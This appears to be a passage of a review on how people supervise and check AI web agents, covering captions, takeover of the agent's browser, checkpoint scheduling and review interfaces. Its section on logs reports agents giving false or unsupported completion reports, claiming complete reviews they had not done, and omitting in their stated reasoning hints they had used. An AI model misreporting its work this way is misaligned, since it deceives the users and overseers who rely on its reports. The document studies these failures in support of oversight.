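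Much of this already exists in separate pieces. Magentic-UI animates the agent's actions in the browser so the user can see what is coming. A model can also output a reason before each action. When Tang and colleagues tested four general-purpose language models as web agents, they required each model to fill in a "thinking" field with every action, before the software carried it out. A captioning system would have to shorten that text and attach it to the right button or link.

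The complaints about the split screen make the idea plausible. With a caption, users would not have to switch between panels, and the person who could only assume that Operator had picked the cheapest product would have seen the reason for its choice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists explanations of actions as one of five practical ways to oversee an agent during a run. Tang and colleagues recommend moving the agent's reasoning into the web page, with highlights, a compact timeline and cues for sensitive actions.

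Tang and colleagues propose their design without testing it, and Mozannar and colleagues report the request for cursor text but did not build it. A fair test would show two groups the same runs with the same text, in a side panel for one group and at the pointer for the other, and count the errors each group caught. Asking people which version they liked would not show which works better, since people can like an interface and still miss errors.

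Captions might even make tunnelling worse, because they draw the eye to the item the agent has chosen. The supervisors who missed a manipulation elsewhere on the page were already looking at that item.

### False, short and fast captions

A caption can also be untrue, since a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Some captions are easy to check. If the page lists every ticket, for example, the user can quickly see whether the agent has picked the cheapest. A caption such as "official price" is riskier because the user may need another website to check it, and a busy user will probably take it on trust. A caption may also seem better supported when it appears right beside a real price than when it appears in a log.

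In the aquarium task, the three-word caption "Select adult ticket" would be accurate but would omit the date of the visit and the choice between resident and non-resident prices. Captions would need to mention whatever the agent had assumed, but an agent can't mention an assumption it hasn't recognized.

The agent's speed limits how useful longer captions could be. In Magentic-UI, agent events are typically about five seconds apart, which is plenty of time to read three words but not much time to compare them with a crowded page. At that pace, a median successful run on WebVoyager would contain more than 20 events and a median unsuccessful one nearly 50. If every event had a caption, the user would soon stop reading them. Tang and colleagues similarly complain that the reasoning existing agents display often changes too quickly to follow.

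It would make sense to show fewer captions on routine steps and slow down for important ones. Research at Apple gives this some indirect support. For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues reviewed existing systems and interviewed eight practitioners about what designers of such agents need to consider. Their categories included explaining the agent's activity, how users make requests, how users keep control, and what users believe the agent can do.

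They then ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a researcher played the part of the web agent for 20 participants in normal runs, runs with errors and runs with risky actions. Users' needs varied by person and situation. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), which appears to be an earlier account of the same study, also lists previews of the task and signs that it has finished among the things designers should consider. A single fixed amount of explanation would probably suit few users, though neither finding shows that users want text at the pointer.

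Captions also miss many of the agent's mistakes because they explain what it does, not what it fails to do, and better wording wouldn't fix this. In the test of bad defaults, two of the language models detected that a box for sharing the user's information was ticked and left it that way. One stated reason was that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one." A supervisor who read this in a text log could have objected, but no caption would have appeared at the pointer, which had no reason to go near the box. Nor would a caption have appeared for the aquarium's residency box or the appetiser section that the agent never scrolled down to.

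## Co-tasking: taking over the agent's browser

When the agent's mistake is something it left alone, such as an unticked box, the user can take over the browser and try the box themselves. This is one part of co-tasking, the shared execution of a task, of which Mozannar and colleagues describe three forms:

- The person interrupts the agent. They pause it, then send a correction, adjust the steps still to come, or work in the browser themselves.
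- The agent asks the person. It may need someone to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors) or to choose a substitute for a product that has sold out.
- The person inspects the work and follows up. They go through the agent's actions or ask questions about them, during the run or after it.

People usually interrupt an agent only after they notice a problem, and the agent asks for help only after it detects one. People can also inspect the page when neither has noticed anything wrong.

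### A handover, step by step

Suppose the agent has opened the aquarium's ticket page and left the residency box unticked, but the user lives in Seattle. In Magentic-UI, the handover would go like this:

1. The user pauses the run. Magentic-UI gives them the browser immediately and displays a notice that they are in control.
2. The user ticks the box, and the page changes to resident prices.
3. The user tells the agent what changed, as the notice asks them to.
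4. The agent resumes when the user sends a message, and the Orchestrator decides what to do next.

Each stage can fail. If the user pauses the agent after it has noted the non-resident price, ticking the box corrects the page but not necessarily the sum. The website may block the user, as happened to two participants who took over but still could not get past a CAPTCHA. The user may forget to mention the box, so the agent's next screenshot shows a different price with no explanation. Or the agent may simply carry on as before. Three participants said Magentic-UI had not taken up their changes to the plan, and one complained that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

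*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that works in the user's own browser and records the user's actions, so the user does not have to report them. Before each action, the extension highlights the button or field the agent is about to use, shows the agent's reason, and waits up to five seconds. If the user does nothing, the action goes ahead.

If the user objects, the extension starts tracking what they click, type and scroll. A language model removes stray movements, translates the rest into the kinds of actions the agent uses, and adds a short description of each. When the user presses "resume", the agent receives these actions together with its own earlier ones.

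This makes the third stage much more reliable, but a list of clicks does not show why the user made them. Somebody might tick the residency box because they live in Washington or because they are curious about the discount. The five-second rule also counts silence as agreement, so everything is approved even if the user has left the room.

According to Mozannar and colleagues, CowPilot supports pausing and resuming but not co-tasking. CowPilot lets a person take control from the agent and hand it back, so the missing feature may be a way for the agent to ask for help.

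### Assigning steps in advance

Users can also decide before the run which steps to do themselves. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) builds this into a document editor for scientific researchers. The agent proposes a plan in the document, and the researcher edits it and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves.

Cocoa borrows from computational notebooks, in which a data analyst runs blocks of code one at a time and can change any block and run it again. With Cocoa, a researcher can run one step of the plan, add papers that the agent missed, and have the next step use the corrected list. They can also change the rest of the plan after seeing a result.

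Feng and colleagues point out that users must stay constantly aware of where an agent has gone wrong in order to interrupt it. A step assigned to the user avoids this by stopping the run at a known point, whether or not anyone has been watching. For example, a museum visitor could let the agent search but choose the date and ticket themselves. But this works only for decisions the user foresees, and few people would think to reserve a step for a residency box they had never seen.

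In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave people more control over the agent than a chat interface did and was about as easy to use. Another seven researchers used it in their own work for a week. Both studies involved research documents, so they are only indirect evidence about web agents. Steps on a live website often depend on pages that have changed by the time someone reruns those steps.

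### Taking over to check, and for other reasons

Four of the twelve Magentic-UI participants took over the browser to check the agent's work. Taking over lets people see more than the agent displayed. They can scroll down to the appetiser section, sort the products by price to check whether the agent picked the cheapest, or tick the residency box and compare the two totals.

Users could often do this in their own browser instead, but it may not show the same thing as the agent's. Magentic-UI keeps the agent's browser separate so that it does not share the user's logins or cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. If the agent has filled a shopping cart, the user's own browser would probably show an empty cart on the same site.

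Checking the agent's work in its own browser can disturb the run. If the user applies a filter to see what else is available and forgets to remove it, the agent may continue from the filtered list and miss most of the products. The user has to restore the page or tell the agent about the change.

People took over more often to get past a difficulty than to check the agent's work. Eight participants took over because the system was slow, and seven because something seemed to have gone wrong. Three valued being able to make choices directly. One got curious and looked up related information that wasn't part of the task.

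Private data was another reason, and people disagreed about it. Two participants wanted the convenience of a system that knew their passwords, two wanted full control over such information, and one wanted a mixture. That person was uneasy about giving the agent even a zip code, but said that their relatives often forgot their passwords and that the average person would probably want the system to fill them in.

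Mozannar and colleagues note that a better model would remove some of these reasons, such as errors, but people would still want to stay in control or explore. In the recordings of 20 people mentioned earlier, Guo and colleagues found that some participants stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong because they feared a mistake they could not undo. They did this especially on tasks they had already had to repeat. This fear may also persist with a better model.

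### Going back to an earlier step

Users who take over act on the page as it is now, which may be too late to fix an earlier error. The four participants who wanted to go back to an earlier step were often thinking of errors that happened while they weren't watching.

The test interface in *When Should Users Check?* shows each of the agent's actions as a node that the user can click to see the screen at that moment. The user marks the first wrong step, and the agent redoes everything from there. Cocoa allows something similar with the steps of a research plan, and the HANSEL prototype lets people correct a reconstructed page after the run.

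These settings are all easier than a live website. The test interface used simulated runs, so its designers controlled what happened at every step, and Cocoa's steps mostly produce text. Magentic-UI saves snapshots of its agents' internal state so that a user can resume an old session, but restoring the agents does not undo changes on the website, such as a submitted form or the sale of a seat to somebody else. Going back should therefore work well when the agent is collecting prices and much less well once it has started to book.

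### Whether people and agents do better together

Huq and colleagues tried CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test tasks on specially hosted websites. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 48 per cent of them alone, people completed 89 per cent alone, and the two together completed 95 per cent. When people worked with the agent, they took an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps themselves, compared with 9.9 steps when they worked alone.

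Llama 8B, a far weaker model, completed 4 per cent of tasks alone. Working with a person, who had to take nearly half of the steps, it completed 81 per cent, fewer than a person would have completed without it.

Three of the paper's authors were the users in this test, and they knew the system and probably knew what to watch for. Huq and colleagues also describe a lenient measure of success, in which the agent marks its own result and the user can overrule it, so an error that neither noticed would count as a success. The test shows that a person can rescue a visibly stuck agent with little effort, but not how many hidden errors people catch.

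Mozannar and colleagues report a similar jump for Magentic-UI, from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent of 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. This result is even weaker evidence about takeover, because a language model replaced the person.

The simulated user was GPT-4o, the same model that powered the agents. It had no tools, so it could not open a page, scroll or click, but it did have the notes that come with each GAIA question, including a human-written plan for solving it. It commented on Magentic-UI's plans and answered the system's requests for help, which came in only 10 per cent of tasks. It was instructed to guide the agents without revealing the answer.

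When Magentic-UI gave no final answer, the simulated user supplied one. This happened in 18 per cent of tasks, or about 29, while the total improvement was about 35 tasks. The supplied answers could therefore account for much of the gain, depending on how many were right. In a second version, the simulated user was a stronger model, o4-mini, without the notes. The score rose to 42.6 per cent, and Magentic-UI asked for help in 4.3 per cent of tasks.

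Mozannar and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in whenever they like. They might be a lower bound for a person who has a worked solution, but people usually give an agent a question because they don't have one. The experiment shows that good advice improves the agents' answers, but it does not test whether a person with a browser would find out that an answer was wrong.

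### Four patterns in 400 runs

Guo and colleagues recorded 400 runs in which people used CowPilot to share a browser with an agent. They attribute 2,748 of the more than 4,200 actions in this collection, called CowCorpus, to the agent and 1,476 to people. However, their per-run averages imply only about 500 human steps, so the 1,476 may count smaller units, such as individual clicks.

The researchers measured how often and how late in the run each participant stepped in, how many steps the participant took relative to the agent, and whether the participant handed control back. They then clustered the participants into four groups.

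| Pattern | How often people step in | When | Whether they hand back control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom; they tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently |

The patterns are a useful description of these participants, but other people might fall into different groups. The researchers chose the number of groups, and each group has five people on average. All the participants were between 20 and 30 years old and knew about agents. They could attempt each task up to three times and choose which run to submit, so the collection may leave out some of the worst failures.

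The patterns also don't show which users checked the agent's work well. The log looks the same whether a hands-off user watched every step and agreed with it or was reading something else.

### Predicting when a person will step in

If an agent could predict when its user would want to intervene, the user would not have to watch. Guo and colleagues trained models to do so at every step, from the history of the run, the current page and the agent's proposed action. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The larger of their two models, Gemma 27B, went from 23.9 to 85.3 per cent.

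This is less impressive than it sounds, because people intervened in only about one step in seven. A program that never called the user would also have been right 85.3 per cent of the time. The table shows what the models did on the 251 test steps, 37 of which contained an intervention. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Interventions it predicted, out of 37 | Calls to the user |
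|---|---|---|---|
| Never call the user | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 34 | About 220 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 21 | 95 |

Before training, Gemma would have called the user at almost every step, and most of its improvement came from calling less. After training, half of its calls were right, but a user who relied on them would have missed 29 of the 37 moments when people actually stepped in. Gemini predicted more of these moments but would also have interrupted the user unnecessarily 74 times.

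The models also learn from when users intervened, which may not be when they should have. If most users overlook an unticked residency box, the data will contain few or no interventions there, and a model could match most users' behavior by predicting none.

Guo and colleagues then built the predictions into a version of CowPilot called PlowPilot and had 16 people use it. Their ratings were on average 36.8 per cent higher than those for the original system. (An earlier version of the paper gave 26.5 per cent.) The rating combines answers to six questions, including whether people felt in control, whether the agent matched their preferences and whether it saved time.

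Only four of the 16 people had used the original system, and they were the ones who accepted an invitation to return. The other 12 never rated it, so much of the comparison is between different people at different times. The higher ratings suggest that people liked having fewer interruptions, but they don't measure whether people let more errors through.

### Pausing when there is a choice to make

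An agent can also pause because the task leaves something open, regardless of what the user is likely to do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Morae*, an agent for blind and low-vision people, who may be unable to follow a live view. They first had four such people use an ordinary web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the remaining tasks, the request had left a preference unclear.

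In one case, a participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the rest. When participants were later interviewed about a sample of the tasks, they said they had been unaware of the choice in 95 per cent of such cases. People can't intervene in a choice they don't know about, which is a strong argument for having the agent raise it.

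Before each step, Morae generates questions about the request, such as whether several products fit it equally well, and answers them from the page and the history of the run. If it finds an ambiguity, it first gathers any missing detail the user needs to decide, then pauses, plays a distinctive tone and presents the options as a short form. For the sparkling water, it would sort the products by price before asking about flavours.

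Peng and colleagues compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks from the week of use, half of which required a pause. A pause counted as correct only if it came at exactly the right step.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Necessary pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Success on tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
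| Success on tasks that did not | 44.8% | 55.5% |

Morae caught more of the choices but did worse on tasks with no choices to make, so its overall success rate was only about two points higher. It still missed three in ten necessary pauses. In a separate study, ten blind and low-vision people completed more tasks with Morae than with Operator and chose options closer to their preferences. These benefits may well justify some extra interruptions for people who cannot glance at the page.

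### Placing checks to save time

*When Should Users Check?* recommends stopping at planned points, even when nothing seems unclear. Six of the eight people in its first study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over. The researchers therefore calculated where to put confirmation points so that the whole task, including repairs, would take the least time.

If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps in a row are all correct is *pⁿ*, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step *m* is *pᵐ⁻¹*(1 − *p*). For an eight-step shopping task with *p* = 0.875, the agent finishes without a mistake only about 34 per cent of the time.

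For every possible checkpoint, the program adds the time the user needs to confirm the work so far to the expected time spent finding a mistake, correcting it and redoing the later steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. The probability that the agent is right can differ between steps. In one five-step example, it is 70 per cent for the first two steps and at least 85 per cent for the others. After confirming step 1, the user checks again after steps 2 and 3, and then at the end.

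The researchers tested this schedule with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and game tasks, and 39 of them preferred it to a single check at the end. It cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29 per cent when the mistake came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent slower.

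The study conditions suited the method. The researchers set the agent's accuracy themselves, whereas a real agent's accuracy on an unfamiliar website is hard to estimate. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The calculation also counts only time, so a wrong payment would count the same as any other step that takes as long to redo.

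It also assumes that the user, when asked, can always tell whether the work is correct. At a checkpoint just after the agent reads the aquarium's prices, the user would still need to know that residents pay a different price.

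## What text logs, screenshots, code and chat can and cannot show

Someone who comes back after a run has ended has to judge the agent's work from a text log, screenshots, links to the pages it used, its replies in the chat, and perhaps some code. Each of these shows some mistakes but not others.

### Text logs

A text log contains both software records and text written by a language model. In the logs that *HANSEL* uses, the software records each action and the page address, for example a search for "Detroit apartments" on a particular site. The model writes the reasoning and usually the summaries, so these are only the agent's own account of its work.

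The participant whose pizza order was wrong trusted such an account, which listed three items when the cart held two. *HINTBench* (2026), a test set for finding risky steps in agents' runs, has a category for this called "state false report", in which a tool or website returns a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome and the agent reports success. In one of its examples, three of five files upload correctly and the agent reports that all five did.

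*MCAIR* (2026) formally defines a false completion report. Let *E* be 1 if the record of the run shows that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and let *R* be 1 if the final report claims completion and 0 otherwise. The report is unfaithful when *E* < *R*, which means that the agent claimed success without achieving it. An agent that admits failure is faithful. So is one that departs from the task and clearly tells the user, which would cover an agent that estimated the aquarium's youth price and labelled it as an estimate. The definition does not treat a mismatch as evidence of deliberate deception.

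Current models misreport often, at least when they work with files and code. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. About 80 per cent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

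A web agent could similarly open only the first page of listings and report that it has compared them all. Web agents may do this more or less often than the file reviewers did, but an agent's claim to have checked everything is poor evidence on its own that it did.

Misreporting is also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated how well the task had gone.

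*Babysitting AI Agents*, a study from October 2026, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find and classify the failures that users described. Of 6,623 failures, 679 (10.3 per cent) were cases in which an agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

That percentage does not measure how often agents misreport, because most of the communities centre on coding or on running language models, people tend to post about striking failures, and nobody can complain about a false report they haven't noticed. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples of 23 types of failure. The types they considered more serious were generally those they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated misreported actions as both serious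 and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, but they are consistent with the pizza example.

### Stated reasons

A log can describe every action correctly and still give the wrong reasons for it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes two gaps, one between stated and actual behaviour and the other between stated reasoning and actual computation. A user can check the log's description of behaviour against the page but cannot observe the computation. In an earlier experiment cited by *Mind the GAP* (2026), when models used a hint, they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 20 per cent of the time.

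The reasoning is still worth reading. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. If web agents behave the same way, a careful reader could catch some errors from the text alone, such as when an agent looking for the lowest rent lists three and picks the second lowest. The paper's measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold with the method used to extract the decision from the text, so statistics in this area may be unreliable.

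The reasoning can also show that an agent did no research. *HANSEL* describes a run in which the user wanted the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia. The agent's reasoning included the phrase "Answering using domain knowledge", meaning it answered from memory. The answer may have been right, but no page supported it, and a user who read only the answer would not have known that.

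### Screenshots

A screenshot shows the page itself, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. A screenshot of the open cart would have shown two items, and one of the aquarium's ticket page could show the unticked residency box. *Babysitting AI Agents* therefore recommends that interfaces give users evidence from the system, such as screenshots or short video replays, so they don't have to rely on the agent's report or search the whole trace.

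Screenshots can be taken too early or show the wrong part of a page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found both problems when preparing finished runs for a later study. Magentic-UI had taken some screenshots before the page loaded. In other cases, it had cited text further down the page without scrolling to it, so no screenshot showed the text. The researchers had to take replacements by hand. Agents can evidently read parts of a page that they never display, so a fact's absence from the screenshots does not prove that the agent invented it.

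Repetitive screenshots may also make the right one hard to find. A user who wants to see the cart may have to go through many nearly identical screenshots of the menu.

A video replay would fill the gaps between screenshots and show whether a page had finished loading. It would still leave out anything below the visible part of the page. Users could also miss actions in it, as the supervisors did in the recordings of Operator. *Babysitting AI Agents* does not test replays, so it isn't clear that people would catch more errors with a replay than with a few well-chosen screenshots.

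### Code

When an agent writes a program, the code shows how it got from its inputs to its answer. In the aquarium task, someone who can read code could confirm that the program counts two adults, multiplies by four visits and subtracts the price of the membership. But the code doesn't show whether the agent found the youth price of 20 dollars on the website or guessed it, so the saving could be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

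Many users can't do even this check. One participant told Mozannar and colleagues that code could be overwhelming and unnecessary for people without a background in computer science. A plain sum with the source of each price beside it would probably help them more.

Checkers may also focus too much on arithmetic because it has a clear right answer. In a later experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of 12 participants checked the calculations in at least some tasks, but participants often missed errors elsewhere in the same work.

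### Chat

Two of the twelve Magentic-UI participants used the chat to ask the agent to verify its own work. The agent may find a mistake if it opens the page again, but if it replies immediately, it relies on the same notes that led to the wrong answer.

In a system with several agents, the agent that replies to the user may not have done the work. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Claude Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Magentic-UI's Orchestrator writes its answers about pages that WebSurfer visited, so it could also repeat WebSurfer's mistakes.

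Asking an agent "Are you sure?" is a weak test for two further reasons. The agent might defend a wrong answer because it judges its own work too favourably, or abandon a correct one because it gives in to the user despite the evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* describes both problems. Reddit users seldom reported either, but 15 of the 17 people who rated an example of an agent giving in had experienced it themselves.

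Questions to an agent work better when the user includes evidence. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent claimed that its change would create any missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user reported this, and found that the code was discarding every instruction meant to create the tables. A web user could similarly tell the agent that the cart contains two items and ask what happened to the third.

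In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out an agent's false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. They selected cases in which the agent eventually admitted the problem, so the cases do not show how often challenging an agent succeeds.

The user could instead have a separate model check the report against the complete record of the run. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 419 reports with the records behind them and asked it to find unfaithful claims. Without further guidance, it scored about 80 per cent on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. With guidance based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found, it scored 93 per cent.

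These results come from coding sessions, but a similar checker could catch the pizza mistake if the record included the contents of the cart. It would be much less likely to flag the aquarium's non-resident price, because the agent read that price on the official page and its report matches the record.

### Source links

A link lets the user visit the website and look beyond what the agent saw. This works well for a fact with a fixed place on a page, such as a recipe's ingredients, but less well when the answer depends on what the agent typed or selected. *HANSEL* points out that if the agent sorted the results by price and filtered them by location, the link may open the page without either setting. The user then has to repeat the search before checking the answer.

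A link can even seem to confirm a mistake. If the agent left the aquarium's residency box unticked, the link will probably open the page with the box unticked too, so the user will see the same price.

### Checking the cheapest flat in Detroit

*HANSEL* includes an agent error in which a user asks for the cheapest student flat in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent correctly applies the student filter and sorts by price, but it searches in Highland Park instead of Detroit. It returns a real flat at a real rent. The table shows where a user could find the mistake in each type of record and how they could miss it.

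| Record | Where the mistake could appear | How it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text log | The recorded search for "Highland Park, MI" | The agent's summary describes a search in Detroit |
| Screenshots | The location box above the results | The agent had scrolled past the box, or the page had not loaded |
| Code | The search location, if the program contains it | The program correctly picks the lowest rent from the wrong list |
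| Chat | The reply to "Which location did you enter?" | The reply to "Is this the cheapest?" repeats the original answer |
| Source link | The address on the flat's own page | The link opens the site without the agent's search |

The best single record here is a screenshot of the results page, because it can show the location, filter and sorting order together. It also makes a missing step easier to notice than the log does. If the agent had searched in Detroit but not sorted by price, the screenshot would show the wrong order next to the word "Sort", while the log would contain no sorting action.

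Some mistakes would not show up in the log, the screenshot, the calculation, the agent's reply or the linked page. Suppose the agent searches correctly for the cheapest flat, but the advertised rents leave out compulsory fees and another flat is cheaper once they are added. All five could be consistent with the wrong choice, so the user would have to think of the fees themselves.

### How much of a run matters

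Even when the record contains the mistake, the user has to find it. To measure this problem, *HANSEL* labelled 96 runs by hand, using logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs came from two sets of tasks, AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web, the latter covering everyday tasks on 136 websites. The study excluded runs without an answer, AssistantBench runs in which the agent never used the web, and open-ended Online-Mind2Web tasks with no single correct answer. This left 22 runs from AssistantBench and 74 from Online-Mind2Web.

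Two researchers independently read each run and marked the steps that a person would need to trace or verify the answer. These evidence steps included search terms, filters, sorting and the facts the agent used. They did not count loading a homepage, scrolling, failed attempts, blocked pages or repeated tries that found nothing new. They treated consecutive steps at the same address as one page, and counted a page as evidence if it contained at least one evidence step.

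| Average per run | Total | Needed for checking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 12.26 | 3.09 | 25% |
| Pages | 5.18 | 2.20 | 42% |

The labellers agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.803 for steps and 0.878 for pages. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Correcting for chance matters because three-quarters of the steps were not evidence, so two people who marked almost nothing would also have agreed on most steps. The labellers settled their disagreements by discussion.

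A user who reads the whole log goes through about 12 steps to find the three that matter, without knowing in advance which they are. Labelling the steps took about 20 hours in total, or more than 12 minutes per run. An ordinary user would not label every step, but few would spend even half that time checking one answer.

The figures probably understate what a user needs to see, because the labellers left out failed attempts. In the aquarium task, the agent's unsuccessful search for the youth price would be the clearest sign that it had guessed. A blocked official website could explain why an agent took its prices from somewhere else. A screen that shows only the pages behind the final answer would be much shorter, but it could hide signs that the answer is unreliable.

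The runs also came from models that got about 40 per cent of their tasks right. Newer agents may take fewer wrong steps, which could raise the share of useful ones, although people may give better agents longer tasks.

### Users who cannot rely on the pictures

A review screen made only of screenshots excludes blind people and many people with low vision, whereas text works with a screen reader. In the week-long study by Peng and colleagues, two totally blind and two legally blind participants could follow what their web agent was doing using a numbered list of its reasoning and actions.

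But text written by the agent can mislead these users, since false reports were common in that study. A sighted user can compare the words "three items added" with a picture of the cart. A blind user with only the log must open the website and check the cart there, which may take much of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

Text taken directly from the page would work better than a screenshot. Next to the agent's claim of three items, the interface could show the cart's own list of two, in a form a screen reader can read. This would also help sighted users, because a short list is quicker to check than a full screenshot.

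Text from the page can also be inaccurate. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, notes that a changing web page's structure, the information it provides to screen readers and its visible state may all differ. For example, a cart could display two items while the page's underlying text still lists three. To catch this, the interface would need to record the text and the picture at the same moment and warn the user when they differ.

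People with low vision may need something different. *Are We There Yet?* included only blind people who mainly use screen readers, and it cautions that its findings may not apply to people who use magnifiers, high-contrast settings or a mixture of sight and sound. A screenshot may be useful to these people if they can enlarge it without blurring the words. High-contrast settings usually change live text but not text inside a picture, so people who use them would also need the page's text beside the screenshot.

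## Annotated screenshots and highlighted web pages

An interface can spare the user much of the search through a long record by marking the places that matter. An annotated screenshot marks the spot on a page that supports one of the agent's claims. If the agent reports a rent of 700 dollars, the user can click on that figure and see a screenshot of the listing with a yellow box around the rent. Five of the twelve Magentic-UI participants asked for something like this, and researchers have since tried several versions.

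### Choosing what to mark

Whoever makes an annotation has to choose a claim, a page and a region of that page, and each choice can hide a mistake. Take the agent in *HANSEL* that looked for the cheapest student flat in Detroit but searched in Highland Park:

- The claim could be the rent, or it could be that no flat in Detroit costs less. An annotation for the rent would be accurate but wouldn't help, because the flat really does cost that much.
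- The page could be the flat's own page or the list of search results. Only the list shows how the agent searched.
- The region could be the first flat in the list or the location box above it. The box shows the mistake most clearly.

An interface could therefore highlight a true fact on a genuine page and still draw the user's eye away from the error.

Users may also draw conclusions from the parts that aren't highlighted. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights possible fallacies in web texts. One person who tried it pointed out that people might assume the rest of the text was fine. Warning labels can cause a similar reaction, called the implied truth effect, in which people judge unlabelled content to be more accurate than it is. Highlights on an agent's run usually mark support rather than problems, so the effect may differ, but users could still assume that only the highlighted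 parts are worth checking.

An interface could also mark contradictions. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a technique for checking a chatbot's statements about a dataset. It highlights supporting data in blue and inconsistencies in red. In the flat search, a red mark on "Highland Park" would be much harder to overlook than a neutral one. But the software would have to detect the mismatch with the user's request, and software that could do so reliably might have prevented the mistake.

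### How people used hand-made annotations

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added yellow highlights to screenshots by hand for two further studies, each with twelve people. Participants imagined they had given Magentic-UI a task and come back to find it finished, and they had to decide whether its answer was right. The earlier study compared three ways of summarising a run, and in all three, clicking on part of the summary opened annotated screenshots. The later, controlled study compared a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI record with a redesigned screen that highlighted both the pictures and the text.

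The researchers based the annotations on the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded one of the task's conditions as met, they presented it as met. This makes the test more realistic, because software that works from the agent's record could easily repeat the agent's mistakes.

Every participant in both studies used the annotations. In the controlled study, one person struggled to find a small detail on a busy screenshot without highlights, and found the annotations especially helpful. Another was glad that an annotation had pointed out a detail, "because I might have missed it".

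But people did not always use the annotations carefully. In the study of three summaries, five participants did not open every screenshot when several supported the same point. Four said that seeing evidence was one reason they accepted a wrong answer. One wrote, "I can see the relevant pieces of information that I would've relied on".

Highlights also keep the user's attention on the sources the agent chose. One participant said that citations from agentic browsers push people to think along the same path as the agent, when the web has many other sources. Another, in the controlled study, said that they were trusting the agent to have searched completely and could "only check like certain facts". An annotation can show a flat's rent, but not whether the agent looked at every flat it should have.

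One participant wanted the highlight colours to match the boxes in a diagram of the run, and another wanted highlights drawn directly on maps. Four asked for links from the screenshots to the websites. The researchers added these links to the redesigned screen, and four people said they were useful. That screen also reduced clutter by hiding unrelated annotations whenever the user selected an item. One participant disliked this because they kept forgetting to deselect the item to bring back the other annotations.

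Neither study isolates the effect of the annotations, because all three summaries had them and the redesigned screen also added a checklist and other features. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made their annotations by hand, and they note that software might produce different ones, whose effect on users would need a separate test.

### Highlights on right and wrong answers

Two experiments have compared the same kind of answer with and without highlights. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave 63 students language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw plain text, while others saw the same answers with coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to facts in the question.

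Some of the same researchers then built a browser extension that highlights web pages, described in *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026). The extension first numbers the visible elements of a page, such as headings, buttons and pieces of text. A language model then answers the user's question and attaches to each factual claim an element's number and an exact phrase from that element. When the user clicks on a claim, the page scrolls to the phrase.

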